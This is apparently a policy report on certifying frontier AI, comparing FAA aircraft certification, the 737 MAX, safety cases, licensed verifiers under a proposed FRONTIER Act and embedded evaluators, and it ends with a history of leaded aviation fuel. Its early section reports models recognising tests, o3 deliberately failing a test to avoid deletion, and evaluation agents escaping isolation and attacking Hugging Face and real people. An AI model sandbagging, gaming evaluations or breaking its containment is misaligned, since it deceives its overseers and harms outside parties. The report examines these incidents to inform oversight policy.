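METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A computer can check whether code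 runs, but only an expert can judge whether a research idea is good, and experts disagree. Regulators would therefore find it easier to set a numerical limit on coding ability than on research ability, even though research ability may worry them more.

### Models that recognise a test

For some risks, assessors need to know how a model will behave when it could do harm, as well as what it can do. The Volkswagen problem is most serious here. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers could tell from the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. This doesn't prove that the model acted on the difference.

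Newer models openly mention that they may be in a test. Another LessWrong post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of cases in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw this so often in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

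Some models have also changed their answers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test given to OpenAI's o3, with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The set-up was artificial, but a certification test could create a similar incentive if a high score led to restrictions on the model.

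Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so investigators could look for it and courts could punish the company, but a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Reading the model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to detect this (Apollo Research, 2026), though it may be getting less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that help AISI catch unwanted behaviour in models before release, and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected.

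The tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

AISI had its own incident, in which agents went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

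A law that requires dangerous-capability tests should therefore also require secure places to run them. A few prescriptive requirements make sense for the testing setup, such as restricted internet access and a person who can stop the test. The law should also specify what happens to a model's release while testing is suspended, because AISI's pause left a gap in testing where the risk was highest.

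### Safety cases

When no single test is good enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

A safety case starts with a specific claim, such as "offering this model through our website will not enable an amateur to make a dangerous pathogen". Suppose the model has enough knowledge to help. The developer might then argue that:

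- its safeguards block nearly all attempts to get that help
- staff will notice and stop the few people who get past them
- nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards

Each part of the argument needs its own evidence. Outside experts could spend several weeks trying to defeat the safeguards, and the developer could send disguised requests to see how quickly staff respond. Hired hackers could try to steal the weights. The developer also has to explain why these results apply to real attackers, who may have more time or skill. An assessor can then challenge the weakest part of the argument instead of checking whether the developer completed a list of tests.

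The developer still can't demonstrate a tiny probability this way. If all three parts are necessary and each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has about an 86% chance, assuming the errors are independent. Backups can improve this, but only if they don't fail together. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and two models trained in similar ways may miss the same attack, much as separately written programs can contain the same bug.

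A more basic problem is that people can treat a safety case as paperwork to support a conclusion they already believe, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. BAE Systems completed a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005. In September 2006 one of the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who conducted the official review, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

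An AI developer would have the same bias, and billions of dollars would depend on the release. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, since people who look for evidence of safety tend to find it. Regulators could pay a separate team to do that, and could require developers to state before testing which results would make them withdraw the claim that the model is safe. With those protections, a safety case is better than an audit of whether the developer followed its own framework, because a safety case requires the developer to justify that claim.

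### Which risks can have a measured limit

Regulators can already set numerical limits on failures that are common enough to count and easy to recognise. For example, a health authority could require that an AI system omit a drug allergy from no more than one in 1,000 summaries of medical records. If checkers found no omissions in 3,000 randomly chosen summaries, they could be 95% confident that the system met the limit. They could keep sampling after the system went into use, which would also catch a system tuned to the original test.

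Protection against weight theft can also have a measured standard, though passing shows only that the hired attackers failed.

A rule for dangerous capabilities should treat success on a test as stronger evidence than failure. If a model completes a task that would help someone cause mass casualties, the developer must apply strong safeguards. If the model fails, the developer gets temporary permission, but only if assessors used a large budget and the score had stopped rising. The permission should end sooner if someone finds a better way of using the model.

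Nobody can yet use measurements to set a meaningful limit on the probability of a catastrophe, or on how often a model would misbehave when it believed nobody was watching. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and a model that recognises tests may hide the behaviour that assessors are looking for. The FRONTIER Act's main outcome standard depends on the probability of a catastrophe.

EASA's treatment of neural networks suggests that a better approach to these risks is to restrict what the system may do until the evidence improves. For example, a company could let an AI agent write changes to a power grid's control software but require an engineer to review them before they take effect. This prescriptive limit would slow the work down. A regulator can justify it while nobody can measure the danger, but should set a date to review the limit so that it doesn't remain after the reason for it has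 gone.

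## Who makes the finding and who can withdraw it

Test results seldom settle whether a new product is safe, so a lot depends on who interprets them. An authority can interpret them itself, the maker can declare its own product compliant, or the authority can rely on people it has authorised. American aviation uses all three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who makes the finding | What the FAA checks before sale |
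|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | FAA engineers and test pilots | The design and the evidence for it |
| Delegation | Employees of the maker, acting for the FAA | The findings it has kept for itself, and how the delegates work |
| Light-sport declaration | The maker | Each finished aircraft and its paperwork, but not the engineering |

### Type certificates, delegates and declarations

A company applying for a type certificate first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show compliance with each. Its engineers then do the analyses and tests. FAA engineers review the results and watch the most important tests, and FAA pilots fly the airplane. Once the agency is satisfied, it issues the type certificate. It also approves the factory's quality system, and each airplane needs its own airworthiness certificate showing that it matches the approved design.

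The FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation, so federal law lets it delegate findings to private individuals and companies. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that designees, including doctors and pilot examiners, did more than 90% of the agency's certification work. A large manufacturer can run a unit of employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the design better than any official could, and most of what they sign is routine, such as whether a seat holds the required load. But the company pays them and decides whether to promote them.

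The makers of light-sport aircraft do nearly all the certification work themselves. Under the 2004 scheme, a company tested its design against ASTM's consensus standards and signed a statement that the aircraft complied. It also promised to let the FAA into its factory on request and to correct safety problems in aircraft it had already sold. An inspector then looked over each aircraft and its documents and issued an airworthiness certificate without reviewing the engineering data.

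In 2008 and 2009 an FAA team visited some of these companies and found that most could not fully show that the aircraft they had declared compliant met the standards. The agency concluded that it should reconsider relying on declarations with so little oversight. The missing records show that a signed declaration is weak evidence when the signer doesn't expect anyone to ask for the data. They don't prove that the aircraft were dangerous, since a small company can build a sound airplane and keep poor files.

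Frontier developers in California make a similar declaration under SB 53, but it is weaker because each developer reports on a safety framework it wrote itself. A light-sport manufacturer declares that it has met a standard written by a committee.

### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

When Boeing certified the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the company's delegated unit of about 1,500. The crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 led to several inquiries into how this arrangement had missed the danger in MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down.

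In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. By then the agency had delegated most of the project's certification plans to Boeing.

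A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a closer examination. The delegates who understood it were not in a good position to demand one. A House committee found that 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal survey had perceived potential "undue pressure" in their delegated work, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

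The failure in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX was mainly one of information and independence, not of performance-based rules. The FAA certified the MAX as an amended version of a design it had first approved in 1967, under the airliner rules in Part 25, which the 2016 rewrite of Part 23 did not change. Those rules do include outcomes, such as the requirement that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable. Someone independent could have challenged the assumption in Boeing's analysis that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, since one of the company's own pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

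The same arrangement also let a simple design requirement go unmet. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the airplane's two angle sensors disagreed. The alert didn't work on most of the airplanes, a fault that an inspector with a checklist could have found. Boeing discovered it in 2017 but kept delivering the airplanes, and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

Still, if a prescriptive rule had required two sensors for any system that moves the tail that far, it would have ruled out the original MCAS. Outcome rules leave more to the assessor's judgement, so a badly placed assessor can do more damage under them.

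Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve individual delegates. Managers who interfere with those delegates now face fines. The FAA must also check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical new features.

The FAA can take back delegated powers in stages. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX airplanes. In September 2025 it returned some of this work, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The alternation let officials compare the company's inspections with their own.

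### Licensing verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organizations, rather than the developers' own employees, assess the largest developers. A verification organization applying for a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods the organization would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Part 23 similarly lets an applicant propose its own means of compliance, but under the Act the assessor makes the proposal instead of the company under assessment.

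Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable mitigation. The independence rules would cover the applicant's funding, staff and leadership, but the bill leaves their content to regulation. These rules will be hard to write because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one.

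The adequacy finding may be harder still. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. If officials took the word "ensure" literally, they might never license anyone. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client, so officials who were too strict about licences could leave developers with no verification at all.

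Once hired, a verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, and its assessments would include models the developer uses only internally. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a private draft first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether they are adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days.

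The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if:

- the verifier's plan was misleading, or the verifier departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work
- the verifier lost its independence from the AI industry or broke its other legal duties
- its methods became obsolete
- the models it verified turned out not to be adequately safe

A verifier could escape the last ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, and perhaps to list every conceivable weakness. The ground also applies only if someone discovers that a verified model is unsafe. To avoid relying on a catastrophe to reveal this, the bill lets the Under Secretary order additional assessments to reproduce earlier findings. It would be sensible to have a different verifier carry these out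 at random.

The obsolescence ground for revocation addresses lock-in more directly than anything in Part 23. But it works only if officials can tell when a method is out of date and are willing to act. Revoking one of only two or three licences could leave a developer without a verifier, which would tempt officials to overlook problems. A power to suspend part of a licence, like the FAA's gradual return of powers to Boeing, would be easier to use.

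The verifier's opinion has little direct force. The bill penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to file a response, but not for leaving a model's safeguards inadequate after an unfavourable opinion. The Under Secretary would have to write regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and these would strongly affect whether the verifier acts as a certifying body or only as a well-informed critic.

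### Audits of a developer's own promises

Illinois's SB 315 relies on auditors instead. The law requires annual independent audits and sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation. The article compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they sign a company's accounts. Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed after approving Enron's accounts.

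The comparison with financial audits makes AI audits look stronger than they are. An accountant checks a company against accounting standards that the company didn't write, while checking an AI developer against its own framework is closer to checking whether a company followed its own bookkeeping manual. If a developer commits in its framework to testing each model for help with pathogens, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and reported the result. A verifier would also have to ask whether the test was hard enough and whether the safeguards were good enough given the result.

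An advantage of compliance audits is that competent auditors should usually agree. The audits can also catch a company that abandons an inconvenient promise just before a launch. The federal bill would require both kinds of review for the largest developers. Its annual auditor would examine internal controls as well as compliance, and could not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid a fee that depended on the result.

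California and Virginia are working out who may do such reviews. According to Transparency Coalition, new California laws set up working groups on standards for verifiers and a public registry of AI auditors, and bar unregistered firms from auditing. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

The federal bill could override some of this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill's preemption clause is aimed at laws such as the California, New York and Illinois safety statutes. If Congress displaced the Illinois audits before any federal verifier had a licence, the largest developers would for a time have only the federal compliance audit, and they could wait up to a year after enactment before hiring an auditor.

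### Competition between private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They say that governments are too slow and know too little about AI to write detailed rules, but that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Under their proposal, a government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private organisations to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulatory services from one of these organisations, but could choose which.

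Competition is supposed to give regulators a reason to invest in new methods, because one that found a cheaper or less disruptive way to reach the required outcome would win customers. Regulators could also pay more than the civil service and hire people who understand the technology. The government would supervise a handful of regulators, which is easier than supervising every AI system.

One objection is that developers will choose lenient regulators. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must check results and revoke the licences of regulators that fall short. This works if the government can measure the results, but for catastrophic AI risks it mostly can't, so a lenient regulator might keep its licence and its customers for years.

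There is good evidence that letting companies choose their auditors makes the auditors less honest. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat traditionally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

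Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and warned against the government paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would adjust their behaviour to how closely the regulators were looking, which would leave the regulators little reason to improve their methods. The researchers recommended rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward from any that missed something they should have found. The bill's threat to revoke a regulator's licence works somewhat like this, but it is a much cruder penalty than withholding a payment.

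The FRONTIER Act would let each of the largest developers choose its verifier. Probably fewer than ten companies would need one, so losing a single client could ruin a verifier. The U.S. House text does not stop a developer from changing verifiers after an unfavourable report, although regulations could. The immunity from most lawsuits would also remove one of the usual reasons for an assessor to be careful.

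It would be better for Commerce to assign verifiers, rotate them every few years and pay them from a fee on developers. This would weaken the price competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but verifiers would still compete for licences and assignments on the quality of their methods, which is the competition that matters most here. The Gujarat experiment can't show how well this would work for AI, because technicians can measure a chimney's emissions again and get a similar number, whereas two verifiers may honestly disagree about a safety framework.

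### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have begun admitting outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can, however, require redactions.

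METR had already been working at Anthropic for two months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

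The team was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. A company that automates its research might improve its models faster than anyone can check them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times that rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what was withheld from readers. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep its confidential information from helping rival developers move faster.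 In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped readers judge whether the acceleration would continue.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, and publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But the same redactions protect the company from its competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Such redactions also aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

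An outsider who can read the private version is useful even with heavy redactions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version was less certain and called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

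In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such reviews can change what a company publishes. After reviewing the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

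OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers, but a delay past a model's launch would leave users without the warning when they need it.

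The work is narrower than the announcement might suggest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot fell far short of that.

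Neither programme amounts to certification, because the evaluators have no public standard to apply and no authority to require a correction. The company also decides whom to invite and whether to invite them back. The FRONTIER Act would change this for its licensed verifiers. Officials could review redactions that seemed excessive, so someone other than the developer and its chosen assessor would know what had been withheld from the public.

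### Withdrawing an approval

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This might require an inspection, a new part or a change to the flight manual, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying. The directive stays in force until the FAA changes or cancels it. The agency can also suspend or revoke the type certificate, or ground a whole fleet by emergency order.

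These powers didn't guarantee that the FAA would act in time. Nine days after the first MAX crash, the agency issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the airplane wrongly pushed the nose down. That December, the FAA estimated internally that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came in March. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the European Union and others had already done so.

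The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could be broader, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development and the company's internal use of it, as well as its release. They could also be narrower, applying only to particular users, purposes or safeguards. For example, the Secretary could stop a model from doing biological research while hospitals continued to use it for their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison.

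A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The MAX was grounded in the United States for 616 days. Keeping an AI model off the market that long would take a provisional order, a final order and six renewals.

Short orders protect a company from an official who acts on weak evidence and then forgets about the case, which is a reasonable concern when a suspension could cost billions of dollars. But the timetable is too tight. A developer could request a hearing ten days after receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the decision took the full 30 days, the Secretary would have only five more to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. After that, the Secretary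 could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, or a final order without a provisional one.

The larger gap is that the bill has no equivalent of an ordinary airworthiness directive, which lets the FAA order a repair without finding that a disaster is imminent. Under the bill, officials who found a serious weakness in a model's safeguards but no imminent danger would have to rely on whatever corrective action the regulations made mandatory. The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A power to order specific corrections by a deadline would fill the gap without requiring a shutdown.

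A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw than an airplane, because the company can switch it off in minutes. Released weights are much harder to withdraw, because nobody keeps a register of downloaded models. An airworthiness directive works partly because every aircraft has a registration and a known owner, and a mechanic checks for outstanding directives at regular inspections.

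The bill tries to extend its orders as far as the law allows. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. These terms might stop an American company from relaunching a suspended model under a new name. But the order probably would not cover a stranger running a copy on a private computer, perhaps in another country, and that person would certainly be hard to find.

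For released weights, then, the useful decision comes before release. The bill treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report, but the developer can publish that report on the same day as the weights. Commerce could order an extra assessment, but the order would come too late if Commerce learned of the release from the announcement. Congress could instead require the largest developers to get a favourable opinion from a verifier before they release weights.

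Supporters of open models would object that this slows outside researchers, who rely on weights to study how models work, and that foreign developers could release their weights anyway. The delay would be a real drawback, but it seems justified for the most capable models because the verifier can end a mistaken delay by approving the release, whereas nobody can undo a release.

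## How leaded fuel became fixed in the aircraft fleet

The FAA can order a repair to thousands of aircraft at once, but only after someone has worked out the repair. For leaded fuel, nobody had a replacement that suited every aircraft. American refiners had stopped selling leaded gasoline for road vehicles by 1996, but most piston-engine aircraft still burn 100LL, a fuel that contains the additive tetraethyl lead.

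The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) lists about 222,000 registered piston aircraft, about 175,000 of which are flying. They burned about 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023, less gasoline than American drivers use in half a day. One company supplies the lead additive to the American market, and it has indicated that it will eventually stop production.

### Knock, octane and lead

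In a gasoline engine, a spark lights a compressed mixture of fuel and air, and a flame spreads across the cylinder, squeezing and heating the mixture ahead of it. If that unburned mixture gets hot enough, it explodes by itself, which engineers call detonation or knock. Knock can cause "catastrophic engine failure", according to the Coordinating Research Council's *AV 28 19 D909 Supercharge Rating* (2026). A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock. In a standard test engine, a fuel rated at 100 resists knock as well as pure iso-octane, a reference fuel.

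Aircraft designers want light engines that produce a lot of power. The National Academies' *Options for Reducing Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft* (2021) gives the power of a four-stroke engine as P = N × V × p / 120, where N is the engine speed in revolutions per minute, V is the total volume of the cylinders and p is the average effective pressure on the pistons. Raising the pressure by 20% gives 20% more power at the same engine size and speed. Designers raise the pressure by compressing the mixture harder or by forcing more air into the cylinders. Both methods make knock more likely, so a more powerful engine of a given size generally needs fuel with a higher octane number.

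Lead interrupts the reactions that cause knock. As the unburned mixture heats up, fuel molecules break into reactive fragments, which attack other molecules and create more fragments. Tetraethyl lead decomposes in the heat and forms tiny particles of lead oxide, which remove many of the fragments before the reaction accelerates out of control. The additive is only about 0.1% of 100LL by weight, but without it the fuel's octane number would fall to about 94.

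Chemists at General Motors discovered in 1921, after testing some 30,000 substances, that tetraethyl lead reduces engine knock, and aircraft began using the additive in 1927. In the 1930s, engine makers designed more powerful military engines around high-octane leaded fuel, and airlines later adopted similar engines. In the 1950s, refiners commonly made six grades of aviation gasoline. Then the airlines and the military switched to jet and turboprop engines, which don't use gasoline, and the remaining market was too small to support several grades.

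By 1972 the industry had settled on a single grade of leaded fuel, 100LL, though no regulator required it. Each airport needed only one tank for it, and nearly every aircraft could use it. The FAA's *UAT ARC Final Report* (2012), written by a committee of manufacturers, fuel companies, pilots' groups and officials, describes the grade as a compromise. The most powerful old engines had to run at reduced power, while simple engines got more lead than they needed, which fouled their spark plugs and made their valves stick.

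### How the fuel entered the law

Until recently the FAA did not regulate what was in aviation fuel. Each manufacturer chose a fuel specification for its engine or aircraft and showed that the product met the safety rules when running on that fuel. The FAA then approved the product for use with that fuel and recorded the specification as an operating limitation, which appears in the approval's data sheet and the flight manual. Federal rules require pilots to obey that limitation.

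For leaded gasoline, that specification is ASTM D910, a consensus standard first published in 1947. It limits properties such as knock resistance, volatility and corrosion, and requires 100LL to contain between 0.28 and 0.56 grams of lead per litre. An unleaded fuel therefore can't meet the specification, even if every engine in the fleet could run well on it.

The FAA's own requirement was fairly open, since an applicant only had to show that the fuel did not make the aircraft less safe or durable. The lead requirement came from a voluntary industry standard and became binding on pilots because the approvals cited that standard.

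Some aircraft are approved only for 100LL but do not need it. From the early 1970s, many manufacturers specified only 100LL because airports sold nothing else. The National Academies thought it likely that many of these aircraft had engines originally approved for 80 or 91 octane. In 2011 FAA staff examined nearly 2,700 data sheets and concluded that 57% of the piston fleet could use 94-octane fuel. Swift Fuels, which sells an unleaded 94-octane gasoline, put the figure at about 68%.

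The manufacturer can add a fuel to an existing approval by amending its type certificate, or another company can do so by obtaining a supplemental type certificate. The rules differ for aircraft outside the ordinary certification system. For example, the owner of a home-built airplane can decide which fuel is suitable, but still has to find an airport that sells it.

### Why cars gave up lead and aircraft did not

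Cars and aircraft once used the same additive in similar engines, but almost everything else about the two cases was different.

| | Cars | Piston aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | About six years in the mid-1970s | About 47 years for single-engine aircraft in 2018 |
| Gasoline used in 2019 | About 400 million gallons a day | Less than 200 million gallons in the whole year |
| Storage | Several tanks at most filling stations | Often a single gasoline tank at an airport |
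| Permission to change fuel | None | A new approval, a new placard and a logbook entry |
| If the engine fails | The driver can usually pull over | The pilot of a single-engine aircraft has to land, wherever it is |

The law also treated road and aviation fuel differently. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate gasoline for road vehicles directly, to protect either health or emission controls. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars had in the 1970s, so carmakers needed unleaded fuel. Filling stations could sell both leaded and unleaded gasoline while the old cars wore out.

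The National Academies explain that EPA had no such power over aircraft fuel. It could set emission standards for aircraft engines, but only after finding that the emissions endangered public health or welfare and consulting the FAA. The President could block a standard if the Secretary of Transportation found that it would make flying more dangerous.

Waiting for old aircraft to wear out would take far too long. American manufacturers built 883 piston aircraft in 2019, some of them for export. At that rate, replacing the active fleet would take almost 200 years.

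Getting new approvals for the existing fleet was also daunting. Many of the manufacturers have closed, and some records of the materials they used are lost, so nobody can look up whether a new fuel would damage a particular seal. Owners have also modified their aircraft, so two airplanes of the same model may need different fuel. Cessna estimated in the 2012 report that 3,000 to 4,000 of its American aircraft, about 5%, had a different engine or a substantially altered one.

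Selling unleaded 94-octane fuel to the aircraft that could use it and keeping 100LL for the rest would have left most of the lead in use, because the powerful aircraft that need 100LL fly more and burn more fuel per hour. The 2012 committee estimated that these aircraft made up about 30% of the fleet but used 70% to 80% of the fuel, so the change would have removed at most 30% of the lead. The National Academies' estimates were lower, at roughly a quarter of the fleet and more than half the fuel. Thousands of small airports would also have needed a second tank.

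### The search for a substitute

In 1990 Congress ordered an end to lead in gasoline for other kinds of engines, and the aviation industry feared that its fuel would be next. The FAA and the Coordinating Research Council, a research body run by the fuel and equipment industries, began looking for an unleaded replacement. According to the FAA's 2026 plan, researchers evaluated 279 experimental fuels and ran engine tests on nearly 80 unleaded blends. Much of the work was a blind comparison of 245 fuels, and the researchers chose 45 of these for tests in full-size engines.

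None of the candidate fuels met every requirement. Replacing a tiny amount of lead took large amounts of other chemicals, which changed the fuel's other properties. The National Academies list the main candidates' drawbacks. Aromatics such as toluene produced soot and could harm some materials. Ethanol and related compounds reduced range and raised concerns about water. Aromatic amines raised octane well but attacked rubber and sealants. A manganese compound behaved most like lead, but it fouled spark plugs and might itself be toxic.

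The octane test caused another problem. Engineers had designed it for leaded fuels, and it predicted how a full-size engine would behave much more reliably with those than with unleaded ones. Lead seems to give extra protection that the test misses, worth up to three octane numbers, so an unleaded fuel rated at 100 could still knock in an engine that ran safely on 100LL. The 2012 committee also found that researchers and engine makers disagreed on how much detonation was too much. The Coordinating Research Council notes that in one standard test, D909, the operator judges by ear when knock begins.

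The researchers were looking for a "drop-in" fuel, one that would work in every aircraft without changes or, usually, new approvals. The FAA (2021) described the goal of its previous 20 years of research as a fuel with "identical performance properties". Aircraft owners wanted this too, and the committee reported that researchers quickly discarded fuels that nearly met this goal. A fuel could fail because it differed from 100LL in a way that might not have mattered. The committee wrote that engineers understood in general terms the effects of departing from D910's limits, but that nobody had studied or quantified them.

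The committee, which the FAA set up in January 2011, reported in February 2012 that a replacement would not be a drop-in fuel for the whole fleet. This finding combined two claims. The first was that an unleaded fuel can't meet a specification that requires lead. The second was that no known unleaded fuel could match the performance of 100LL in every engine and also satisfy the other safety requirements. The second claim was empirical, and better chemistry could have changed it. Neither claim ruled out a fuel that worked in most aircraft as they were and in the rest after modifications.

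The committee recommended testing candidate fuels at a single FAA centre, so that the same data could support both an industry specification and FAA approval. At the time, developers had to produce much of the evidence twice. The committee expected the programme to take 11 years and cost $57.5 million in public money, plus $13.5 million in help from industry. Later that year, the FAA's *Aviation Gasoline* (2012) gave a target of 2018 for making an unleaded fuel available to most of the fleet, far sooner than the committee's schedule suggested. The test programme began in 2014.

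### The health evidence and the 2023 finding

Lead harms children's developing brains, and scientists have found no level of exposure that is clearly safe. The amount of lead in American air has fallen by 99% since 1980, according to the EPA, mostly because of changes outside aviation. The EPA's *Finding That Lead Emissions From Aircraft Engines That Operate on Leaded Fuel* (2023) estimates that piston aircraft emitted 560 tons of lead in 2008 and 470 tons in 2017. Their share of the national total rose from 59% to 70% because emissions from other sources fell faster.

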